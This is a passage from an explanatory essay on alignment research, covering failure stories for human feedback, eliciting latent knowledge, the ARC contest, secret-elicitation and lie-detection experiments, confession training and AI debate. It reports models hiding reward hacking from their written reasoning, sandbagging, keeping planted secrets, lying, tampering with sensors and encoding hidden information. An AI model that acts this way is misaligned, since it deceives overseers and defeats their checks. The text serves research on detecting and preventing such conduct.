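The developers then have two bad options. If they refuse to use a model they can't check, they fall behind competitors who use theirs. Christiano has compared people in this position to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on quantities that are easy to measure. Such a company would use up everything it didn't measure, including the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers. If the developers do use the model, the camera problem returns. A plan may depend on computers outside the cameras' view that eventually take over the cameras, and amplification gives people no way to find this out.

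This argument is less secure than the one about human feedback because it depends on the claim that nobody can divide up the search. In the comments on his essay, Christiano grants that it isn't obvious amplification must fail, and says he doesn't think anyone has written a very clean argument that it does. He rejects amplification as a complete solution because nobody has refuted a story in which it fails, but he has no proof that it can't work.

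### A world model that leaves people out

Christiano's third method is meant to make the system's knowledge understandable from the start. *Notes on Learning the Prior* traces it to his view that neural networks use the wrong prior, meaning the wrong starting assumptions about which explanations are plausible. Suppose every poisonous mushroom in a set of labelled photographs has white gills and happens to grow on dark soil. Two rules fit the labels equally well, one about gills and one about soil. A network may learn the soil rule and fail on mushrooms that grow in grass. A person would find the gill rule much more plausible, even without knowing anything about mushrooms.

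Imitative generalization puts the human prior in place of the network's. It searches over explanations z that people can understand, perhaps with assistants to help them, and picks

z* = arg max [log P(z) + Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)].

P(z) is how plausible people find the explanation z, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is how likely they would consider the known answer yᵢ to question xᵢ if z were true. Since the search must cover far more explanations than people could read, networks learn to imitate both judgements. People then use z* to answer new questions, and another network learns to imitate those answers. For the mushrooms, z* would be the rule about gills. For video, Christiano hopes z* would be a model that lets people predict the next pixel and work out whether somebody is hacking the camera.

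He calls the algorithm "quite vague" and treats it as a family of methods, so his failure story has to cover the family's most obvious members. In the story, the AI system learns to model the world entirely as atoms, and it predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. The video it has to predict is stored on a computer that is also in the simulation, so the system can read the video's bits from the simulated hardware. It never has to learn which atoms make up a person or a camera.

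Suppose the search could add a dictionary that links atoms to the things people care about. Plausibility can be measured in bits, with each extra bit halving P(z). If the physics takes 1,000 bits, the rule for reading off the video takes 200 and the dictionary takes 5,000, then log₂ P(z) is −1,200 without the dictionary and −6,200 with it. Both versions predict every pixel equally well, so the search leaves the dictionary out. This happens even if the dictionary is entirely true, because adding any statement that isn't already certain makes an explanation less probable, and only better predictions can make up for that. People who receive the chosen explanation can predict the video perfectly by running the simulation, but they still can't tell whether anyone is hacking the camera.

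Christiano soon noticed that this story is impossible. The simulation has to include the computer that holds the data, and no computer can simulate in full detail a world that contains it. (AIXI has a similar trouble with worlds that contain AIXI.)

A real computer could record the state of only a tiny fraction of its own atoms. A one-terabyte drive stores about 8 × 10¹² bits and might weigh 50 grams, which is about 10²⁴ atoms. Recording one atom's position and velocity as six 32-bit numbers takes 192 bits, so the drive could keep track of about 40 billion atoms, enough to make a speck of silicon roughly a thousandth of a millimetre across.

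The contradiction helped only temporarily, because the argument about the dictionary applies to any model, atomic or not, whose concepts differ from people's and that can get from those concepts to the video without using human ones. A real system would have to represent much of the world with shortcuts, but these could be at a lower level than people are used to. Christiano thinks it more realistic that they would be simply alien. For example, a system might predict a street scene from recurring patterns of movement that cut across people, cars and shadows. Adding a dictionary from those patterns to human concepts would still make the explanation less plausible, so the search would still favor explanations without it.

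The repaired story needs one more assumption, that human concepts add almost nothing to what the alien model already predicts. An exact simulation makes no errors, so human concepts could never improve its predictions. A model built from shortcuts does make errors, and a dictionary that helped correct them could save more than the 5,000 bits it adds. Over ten million frames of video, saving a thousandth of a bit per frame would save 10,000 bits, and the search would then include the dictionary. The assumption could well be true, since the model may capture the same regularities in its own terms, but it gives a defender a specific claim to dispute.

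Christiano concluded that the repaired story could probably happen, and he went back to improving or replacing the method.

### When a story is strong enough

As in the builder-breaker game, Christiano rules out a method if there is a single plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or can't compete. He told a commenter that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible", so the method's defender has to show that the story is implausible. Saying that it sounds strange isn't enough, because Christiano expects concrete stories about the worst case to sound strange.

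A defender can show that the story contradicts itself, as the original version about atoms did. The defender can instead name an assumption about the world that the story violates, and argue that people can safely rely on it. Christiano's own example is the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy an AI system could use to gain influence, people could use AI to pursue a matching strategy on their own behalf without falling behind. If he accepts an assumption like this, he discards every story that violates it, but any method he then finds is safe only if the assumption is true.

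If he can't think of a story in which a method fails, he fills in more details of the method, because a precise method is easier to attack than a vague one. If a fully precise method still survives, he wants people to build it and test it in practice. Even then, he expects only some convincing arguments and years of searching without finding a failure, not a proof of safety. If every method fails, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as a success.

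Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the approach but asked how Christiano can tell that a story is compelling enough to send him back to looking for a new algorithm. Shah pointed out that years earlier, people had raised a hard case for amplification, which seemed unlikely to be able to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. The later argument about knowledge that assistants can't reach looked to him like a clearer and more general version of the same objection, so he asked what had changed.

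Christiano replied that amplification had probably always had failure stories. He had discussed the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, but thought then that the learning might happen inside the process of dividing up questions. Until mid-2017 he thought something like amplification could plausibly work without too many big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed more fundamental additions. He had also moved to applied work during this time, and he needed many worked examples to see clearly what a safe method had to achieve. He sees no clean line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm.

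His answer only partly settles Shah's question. A researcher can use the low bar to tell that a method isn't finished, but not to decide whether to repair it or drop it. Christiano seems to have made that decision by judging how large the repair would have to be. This also explains how he could have a failure story for amplification and keep working on it for years without breaking his own rules.

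### Are the imagined networks too simple?

Many people doubt these stories because they involve networks that nobody expects to see. In Christiano's examples, a network simulates low-level physics or makes deductions from a list of axioms.

Christiano agrees that real networks will be messier but expects capable ones to include steps that resemble the simple cases, such as deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics at some level of detail. He hasn't seen a proposal that works because a network is complicated, so he doubts that one that fails on a simple network would succeed on a complicated one. He thinks a method is more likely to handle simple networks and fail on complicated ones, in which case he can work on the complicated ones later. His one exception is for failure stories that are implausible because they need the system to be too weak, for instance unable to understand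 roughly what people want.

He also observes that a larger and messier network is more likely to have some part with a desirable property, but less likely to have that property in every part. Suppose each part of a network has a 90 percent chance of being understandable, independently of the others. With 50 parts, people can almost certainly understand at least one, but the chance that they can understand all 50 is about 0.5 percent.

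This reply is strong against a proposal that needs every part of a network to be safe or understandable. It is weaker against one that needs only one readable part, such as a signal that reliably appears when the system is deceiving someone. Complexity could help that kind of proposal, so a simple network without such a signal would be an unfair test of it.

The reply also doesn't show that a particular simple network is a good stand-in for real ones. A defender of imitative generalization could argue that a system trained largely on human writing has to learn human concepts, because the words it predicts are about them. Christiano's rules encourage this kind of answer because it makes an assumption explicit, so people can examine it. It would still leave open whether the system's other knowledge, about proteins or computer networks for example, comes in a form people can understand.

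### A penalty on a model's written reasoning

Christiano could reject human feedback without evidence that his first story had happened, but an accident at Google now provides some evidence about one part of it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the developers didn't intend) accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers read it for signs of trouble.

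Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), measures the effect. Open discussion of shortcuts, which Google measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61 percent during training. Over the same period, features of the model's solutions associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

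These last two figures are shares of the shortcuts the model took, so they don't show how often it took one. As a rough guide, if the number of shortcuts rose by 26 percent, as the features associated with them did, there would be 1,260 at the end for every 1,000 at the start. The number the model didn't mention would rise from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would fall from 888 to about 801. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would think the problem had shrunk slightly, when it had grown by 26 percent. An overseer who counted hacking-related terms would be even more misled.

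Google compared this with a similar run in which the model's thoughts were hidden. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

The result supports the step in Christiano's story where optimization improves what the overseer sees but not what the system does. This happened without any elaborate plan, since a model trained with a penalty on certain words can avoid the penalty by leaving out those words while still using the shortcut. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

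The incident didn't include the more alarming steps in Christiano's story. The model didn't acquire resources or take control of the equipment that recorded its behaviour, and nothing in the figures suggests that it foresaw the penalty or tried to hide anything. Google could still detect the shortcuts by examining the solutions, whereas the raters in the story have only the video. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such concealment occurs elsewhere.

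Someone who uses an average-case standard has reason to give the first story more weight after the incident, because it shows that ordinary training can produce one of the story's steps by accident. The incident raises the probability of the whole story much less than the probability of that step, since the later steps require a system that can plan around its overseers.

By Christiano's standard, the camera story rules out human feedback as a complete solution. The story about knowledge that assistants can't reach narrows the claim for amplification, which he still uses to help people understand the explanations in imitative generalization. The original story about atoms depended on its idealization, but the repaired version does not, so imitative generalization has to change. Christiano and colleagues next tried to train a separate reporter to answer questions about what a model has learned.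 The first difficulty was a reporter that merely imitates a human's answers.

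## Eliciting latent knowledge

In the problem that Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the vault through a camera but can't operate it themselves. A network called the predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. As in Christiano's camera story, the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video people should rate highest.

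Some sequences end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture in front of the camera, and their videos look perfect. But a predictor that gets such a video right must represent the tampering somewhere, because the tampering produces the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the task of training a system to report such facts. If people could ask whether the diamond is still in the room and rely on the answer, they could reject these sequences without understanding how the trick works.

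### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in plain language. People train it on simple scenarios, in which a weak AI runs the vault and anyone can tell what happened. They hope it will also answer honestly when a stronger AI runs the vault and people can no longer check the answers.

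To describe what could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, such as where the diamond is and what the camera shows, together with the probabilities that link them. Inference means working out the likely values of the hidden variables from the visible ones. The predictor's variables may look nothing like a person's. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location.

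The intended reporter is a direct translator, which converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, it might search space for the diamond and check whether its location is inside the vault. But training could instead produce a human simulator, which uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If the video shows a diamond, it answers that the diamond is there.

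The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly, because people's conclusions about the simple scenarios are correct. Mistakes in the labels would favor the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 scenarios, the direct translator matches 99.5 percent of the labels, while the human simulator can match them all by copying the mistakes.

### Better training data

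One remedy is to train on harder scenarios in which somebody knows the truth. A trusted operator could run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, checks them, and concludes that nobody touched the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the label wrong, while a direct translator gets it right.

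But a better simulator could check for all hundred. An observer would understand anything the operator did once somebody explained it, so a reporter that reasons like an extremely thorough person would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows, such as a way to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless.

AI assistants could teach people that physics by running experiments and explaining the results. Christiano and colleagues assume that the assistants are honest and as helpful as they can be, but object, much as they do to iterated amplification, that gradient descent may find some knowledge far more efficiently than people can. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take much less computation to train than one that can also explain why. If developers can use only slightly more computation than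 the predictor took, their assistants may never catch up with it. A reporter that simulates people with such assistants would then miss whatever they hadn't learned. Imitative generalization might close this gap, but the explanation it finds may not include diamonds at all.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that better feedback can never guarantee that a system states what it believes. Its example is a system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the developers judge answers about it by what they infer from the same reports. Suppose their judgements and the system's beliefs are both right throughout training. A system that states its beliefs then earns the same reward as one that predicts the developers' verdict, so a training method that uses only behaviour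 has no basis for preferring the honest one. The theorem does not rule out a method that produces honest systems most of the time, or methods that examine the system's internals.

### Penalties on the wrong reporter

Christiano and colleagues next consider how each reporter computes its answers. They add a regularizer (a penalty on some property of the reporter's inner workings) to the training, and look for one that penalizes the human simulator more than the direct translator.

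A penalty on complexity favors a translator over a human simulator only if the translator is smaller. That seems likely for a single question, because the translator only has to find a few concepts in the predictor, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks. But the translator grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones, and the simulator doesn't. Suppose the simulator takes ten million parameters. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, a translator that finds the diamond might take a thousand, and the penalty selects it. If the predictor uses physical fields, or patterns that match no human idea, the translator might take a billion, and the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues grant that the example from physics is unrealistic, and that nobody could extend it forever because the physical world has finite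 complexity. But the counterexample only requires one possible predictor for which the translator is larger than the simulator.

A penalty on computation time is harder to defeat, because a simulator has to reconstruct events from the video, which can be extremely difficult, while a translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. Translation can still be slow. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on 1 percent of them, the translator has to read 10¹¹. The breaker also replies that the training questions may never require difficult inference. A simulator couldn't read a message in a strong cipher, but the predictor probably couldn't either, so the translator would gain no advantage. Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a clever set of questions on which translation is reliably faster, and they leave the search for one to future research.

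Another penalty uses the order in which the predictor computes things. It increases with all the computation behind whatever the reporter reads. Suppose a robber steals the diamond at step 40 behind a painted screen, and people notice when the screen tears at step 90. A direct translator can answer after step 40, but a human simulator has to wait until step 90 to determine what people will see.

A more careful robber disables the camera at step 10, in a way that nobody will ever notice, and decides at step 40 whether to take the diamond. From step 10 onwards, people are certain to believe that the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber later takes it. A reporter that stops as soon as it has computed either the truth or what people will believe can answer thirty steps before an honest reporter. In the training scenarios people's beliefs are true, so this shortcut never reduces accuracy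 there, and training may produce a reporter that uses it if it sometimes saves time.

People could also compare answers across scenarios. A human simulator reports tampering when it is visible but denies it in an almost identical scenario where it is hidden, which looks suspicious. A bad reporter might learn to give consistent answers, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument that it could do this easily "very far from watertight".

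### Is the Bayes net a fair assumption?

A method held to the worst-case standard has to work for any possible network, so the builder can't reply that real networks don't run tidy inference on a Bayes net. Christiano and colleagues also tried other simple cases and found similar counterexamples.

This rule is fairer than it looks, because the Bayes net helps the builder in one respect. It guarantees that there is a definite fact about what the predictor believes and that a correct translation exists, while for a real network there may be neither.

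Other assumptions rule out more proposals. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center's rules for a public contest, lists them. Translation can be arbitrarily complex and slow, while simulating a person's inference takes little computation. The predictor is enormous but has a short description, as a world with simple physical laws does. It can sometimes predict what people will believe before it can predict what is true, and people can never discover some kinds of tampering afterward, whatever they do. Contestants had to handle all of these at once, or argue that some were impossible or inconsistent with one another.

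Contestants could not answer a counterexample by arguing that the combination was unlikely. If training on human writing usually makes translation short, that could be the most useful fact to know about the networks people actually build, but it doesn't answer a worst-case counterexample. This rule is fair to someone who claims a guarantee, but a method's failure against one counterexample shouldn't be taken as evidence that it usually fails.

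The Bayes net on the human side needs a different defence. Nobody knows how future networks will reason, so a cautious researcher can prepare for many possibilities, but people already exist, and they do more than run inference on a fixed set of variables. The defence is that the builder may use anything else people can do. For example, one proposal has AI assistants teach people new physics, which gives them new variables, and the breaker had to answer it with an argument about the resources it would require.

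### The prize contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran the contest in early 2022. It offered $5,000 for any strategy that handled every known counterexample, so that the breaker would have to invent a new one. The top prize of $50,000 was for an idea ARC hadn't considered that was either especially promising or needed a new idea to break. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards from the first 30 proposals. By the end, according to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it had received 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, but nobody won the top prize.

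The prize-winning proposals had survived the existing list of counterexamples, and ARC then published a new one for each family of winners. Several entries tried to make honesty useful to another AI system. *ELK contest submission*, by Krakovna, Varma and Kumar, made the predictor depend on the reporter's output. A human simulator should pass on less information about the world than a direct translator, so it should lead to worse predictions. ARC replied that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Some entries restricted the wording to prevent this, but a reporter could still hide information in answers that nobody can check, such as claims about what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

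Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes of answer. Suppose that in a series of robberies, a false screen goes up in front of the camera in 1 second, then ½ a second, then ¼, and so on. Once the screen rises fast enough to go up between two frames of the video, a human simulator's answer flips from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the vault has changed. But two similar events may look very different inside the predictor. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning, so the honest reporter's answers change suddenly instead.

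ARC was less sure of its reply to entries that compressed the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct what a person would see. A bad reporter could in theory defeat this compression with an ideal code based on human beliefs, but ARC didn't know whether any reporter could compute such a code in reasonable time. Many of its other replies relied on the same case, in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. No entry got past ARC's final set of counterexamples.

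One family of entries that won no prize trained a model to imitate a series of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that it would extrapolate to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a language model on many levels of oversight and then asking it to act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. ARC's counterexample to the original entries was a model that learns how the labels at each level were produced. Nobody produced labels at the ideal level, so training does not determine what this model does when asked for them.

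None of this proves that ELK is impossible. In the 2021 report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50 percent. He and his colleagues suspected that the failures might be separate technical problems with particular methods rather than signs of a fundamental obstacle.

### Planted secrets

A method may still work on the networks people train even if every version of it has a theoretical counterexample. To test this, researchers need a model with latent knowledge that its outputs don't reveal, and they usually make one themselves.

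Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of language model to keep a secret. The first gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The second follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, but refuses to reveal the instruction. The third answers as though it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, but denies knowing. A smaller model, the auditor, then uses various techniques to try to guess the secret.

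The best technique was a crude one in which the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as a phrase announcing the secret, and let the model finish the sentence. This and a variant in which the model wrote the user's side of the conversation gave the auditor a success rate of over 90 percent on the hidden instruction and the user's gender. (A coin toss would get the gender right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instruction.) Most techniques failed when the researchers asked directly about the secret word, because training had strongly suppressed that word in English, but asking for it in another language helped.

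Tools that read the model's internal state raised the auditor's success less. In an earlier draft, these tools had seemed much more effective because training on a narrow set of examples had left an artificial trace of the secret in the network. The researchers removed this advantage by adding ten times as many unrelated conversations to the training data.

These experiments show that a model's refusal to say something can be shallow. They don't test translation, because the auditor was looking for a word, an instruction or a gender, which people already have concepts for. The ELK counterexamples concern knowledge that the predictor holds in unfamiliar terms and that the reporter never learned to read.

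### Lie detectors

A lie detector for language models is meant to detect whether a model believes what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out that a model trained to call the sky green may not be lying, because it may have come to believe this or learned to say it as a reflex. They found limited evidence that the models in seven existing families of test models believed the opposite of what they said.

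Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute trained 13 models whose written reasoning states a belief that their answers deny. They also checked whether some of these beliefs influenced other tasks. For instance, they asked models trained to believe that the user is a woman to translate a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. On questions like this, models built on one base model acted on their hidden belief about gender in 60 percent of cases, and models built on a newer one did so in 78 percent.

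The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
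| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A judge model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars. This overstates the judge's ability, because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. In tests on 31 models told to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Nobody has shown the same for trained liars.

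Even the better scores are too low for a safety argument. On one large model told to lie, the best probe reached 0.91. If it caught 91 percent of lies and passed 91 percent of honest answers, and 100 of 10,000 answers were lies, it would flag 91 lies and 891 honest answers, so about nine in ten alarms would be false. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest also often flag fiction and role-play as deception.

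Cooney and colleagues also point out that all such tests are circular. To label an answer as a lie, researchers must already know what the model believes, so they can only use lies that some method can detect. A human simulator is worrying precisely where people have no other way to learn the truth, so good scores on these tests would not rule one out. Developers can learn more from poor scores, because the detectors failed on simple beliefs that the models had written down in their reasoning.

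### Training models to confess

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) describes a way to train a model to report its own misbehaviour. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and the model keeps any reward it earned by cheating on the answer.

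The researchers are assuming that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a false confession would fool the judge half the time. An honest one earns more reward on average if the judge accepts it more than half the time, which is likely when the confession points to a fault that the judge can check.

One experiment used a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The tasks specified how many words each sentence should have, for example alternating between 12 and 18. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge noticed fewer of its failures as training went on. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent.

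In tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, a newer version of the training generally made models more likely to admit a fault. It appeared to do worse on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Most of those misses were borderline, with the model admitting that it gave wrong answers but not that it did so to stay within the maximum score allowed for deployment. Models also confess less reliably when they fail through confusion than when they mean to cheat.

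Like the penalties on complexity and computation time, confession training relies on the truth being easy to report. In the word-count task, the judge can check a confession by counting the words in any sentence it names. A judge who reads that the diamond is a fake but sees flawless footage of a diamond has no similar way to check. If the judge trusts the footage, training rewards the human simulator. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly to everything people ask about but not to things they don't know to ask about.

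Other researchers keep the honest part separate from the main model, like the reporter in the vault example. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), an honest persona is stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that is switched off while the main model works. Training the persona therefore can't change the main model's behaviour. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains one adapter on many models with known behaviours to describe what each has learned, then tests it on models not used in training.

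Both rely on honesty spreading from cases people can check to cases they can't, as in the original plan for the vault. There is some evidence that it can. *Split Personality Training* describes earlier work in which models that learned to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted to hidden goals in adversarial tests. But researchers had planted those goals, so they could tell when a confession was true.

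A closer test of ELK would use overseers who know less than the researchers and train a reporter only on the overseers' labels. The researchers could then check whether the reporter states facts that the overseers missed. Success would support an average-case claim, but a reporter that simulates someone as well informed as the researchers would also pass.

By the worst-case standard, the human simulator rules out any plan that trains a reporter on behaviour alone. The penalties on complexity and on late-computed facts also fail by that standard, while the penalty on computation time needs to be repaired with a set of questions on which answering honestly is reliably faster. These verdicts hold even if real networks aren't Bayes nets, but they assume that translation is sometimes harder than simulating a person, and none of these experiments measures how hard translation is. The narrower claim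 that confession training can bring out misbehaviour a judge can confirm still stands.

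## Debate between AI systems

When people see flawless footage of a fake diamond, debate gives a second AI system a reason to tell them that the diamond is fake. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, answer the same question and take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

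Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali because it is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. The traveller hears one of the enormous number of lines of argument the two could have had. If both debaters made the best argument they could at each step, that line is evidence about all the others, much as a beginner can guess which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching a single game.

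Debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Irving and colleagues call this an empirical question, but they also prove a theorem about an idealized version of debate.

### What a weak judge can settle

In the ideal version, the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, a program can work out who wins a turn-limited game of Go by trying every line of play. The number of lines is enormous, but the program only has to store one at a time.

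According to the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge H for which optimal play leads to the right answer. The answer to a question q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

In words, Alice can open with a statement x₀ so that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with a statement x₂, and so on until the judge accepts. A judge working alone can answer only questions that take polynomial time. A judge who checks a solution proposed by a single system can also answer questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. PSPACE contains both classes and almost certainly much more.

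Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are below a million. Alice says 78,499, but the correct answer is 78,498. She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, and gives 41,539 and 36,960. At least one of these must be wrong, and Bob points to the first, which should be 41,538. Alice then splits that half's total in the same way, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and check whether that one number is prime.

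The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for problems in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. Making the question a thousand times longer adds a fixed number of bits to the bound.

These results idealize both the debaters and the judge in ways that favour the proposal. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. The judge never makes a mistake about the last small step.

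### One flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported experiments in which people debated physics questions before human judges. They had found ways to stop several kinds of cheating. For example, they introduced cross-examination to keep debaters from changing the meaning of a vague statement. In cross-examination, a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument is under discussion. But they had not found a way to stop obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that something is wrong but neither can find it.

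Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number chosen to be extremely hard to factor. A quick test proves that it isn't prime. Alice nevertheless claims that it has no prime factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could reliably tell which, he could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range. Because the number is so hard to factor, he has to guess, and guess again when Alice divides the range he picked.

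Suppose Alice's argument has 1,048,576 steps, all of them necessary and exactly one false. Bob reaches a single step by choosing between halves 20 times, because 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. If he can only guess, he has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of reaching the false step. If he misses it, the judge checks a true step, and Alice wins with a false claim.

If Bob would certainly find a flaw in a false claim, then his failure to find one shows that the claim is true, and a judge who started out 50 percent confident in it could go to 100 percent. But a Bob who guesses is almost as certain to fail when the claim is false as when it is true, so his failure should move the judge only from 50 percent to 50.00002 percent. A thousand debates with independent guesses and no flaw found would bring the judge to only about 50.02 percent. Bob can insist that there must be a flaw somewhere, but a dishonest Bob could say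 the same about a sound argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would cause trouble, because Bob could perhaps convince the judge that flaws are easy to find in a primality proof but not in a search for factors. In the physics debates nobody could make that kind of distinction, because the honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. To favour the honest side, judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident about a single step, which is probably too much to ask.

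A debater with a wrong answer can obfuscate by picking a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and is about 50 percent likely to be true otherwise. The debater argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After ten independent sub-claims of this kind, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, but neither side knows which are false.

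The counterexample is consistent with the theorem, because a Bob with unlimited computing power could factor the number. It shows that the assumption of unlimited computing power had removed the difficulty of finding a flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited to polynomial time, people can trust only what a randomized polynomial-time check of a written proof could confirm. People can still rely on arguments small enough to search, and on arguments so robust that only many flaws could make them wrong.

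### Writing the argument out in full

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) consider only arguments that the debaters can search completely. Their simplest protocol has three steps.

1. Alice writes down every step of a calculation that settles the question.
2. Bob repeats the calculation and names a step where Alice went wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking people if it calls for human judgement.

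If the calculation takes T steps, an honest debater needs a running time on the order of T·log T to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

Alice can no longer use her argument about RSA-2048, because she would have to write out a division for every possible factor up to about 10³⁰⁸. Bob's primality test is short enough to write down.

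A second protocol allows for disagreement among people. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out those with serious flaws. For each study, she states the probability that a human rater would find such a flaw, say 3/4. She and Bob then jointly draw a random number that neither can control, which decides whether the study counts as seriously flawed. If Bob disputes the 3/4, the judge asks many raters and compares the share who find a serious flaw with 3/4.

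Small errors could add up over a long review. The theorem therefore assumes that if the probability of each human judgement changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K·δ. An honest debater then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repeating the debate raises this figure. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the review. With K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge still needs about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step, though a practical version might need far fewer.

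The main drawback is that Alice must produce a complete argument that people could check if they had the time. For a large program, she would have to justify every part of the code in writing. A system that learned a useful rule from millions of examples may be unable to produce such an argument. Christiano raises the same objection to iterated amplification.

### Assigning probabilities to sub-claims

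*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that follow a single branch of an argument. Bob now only has to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives his own probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice divides the current claim into sub-claims that together settle it.
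3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. Alice bets on whether Bob's earlier probability for the claim was too high or too low, compared with what his new probabilities imply.
5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the end of the chain, people judge the last sub-claim, and Alice's final bet is against Bob's probability for it.

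The stakes grow each round, so if Alice is honest and eventually catches Bob in an error, she wins back more than she lost in earlier rounds.

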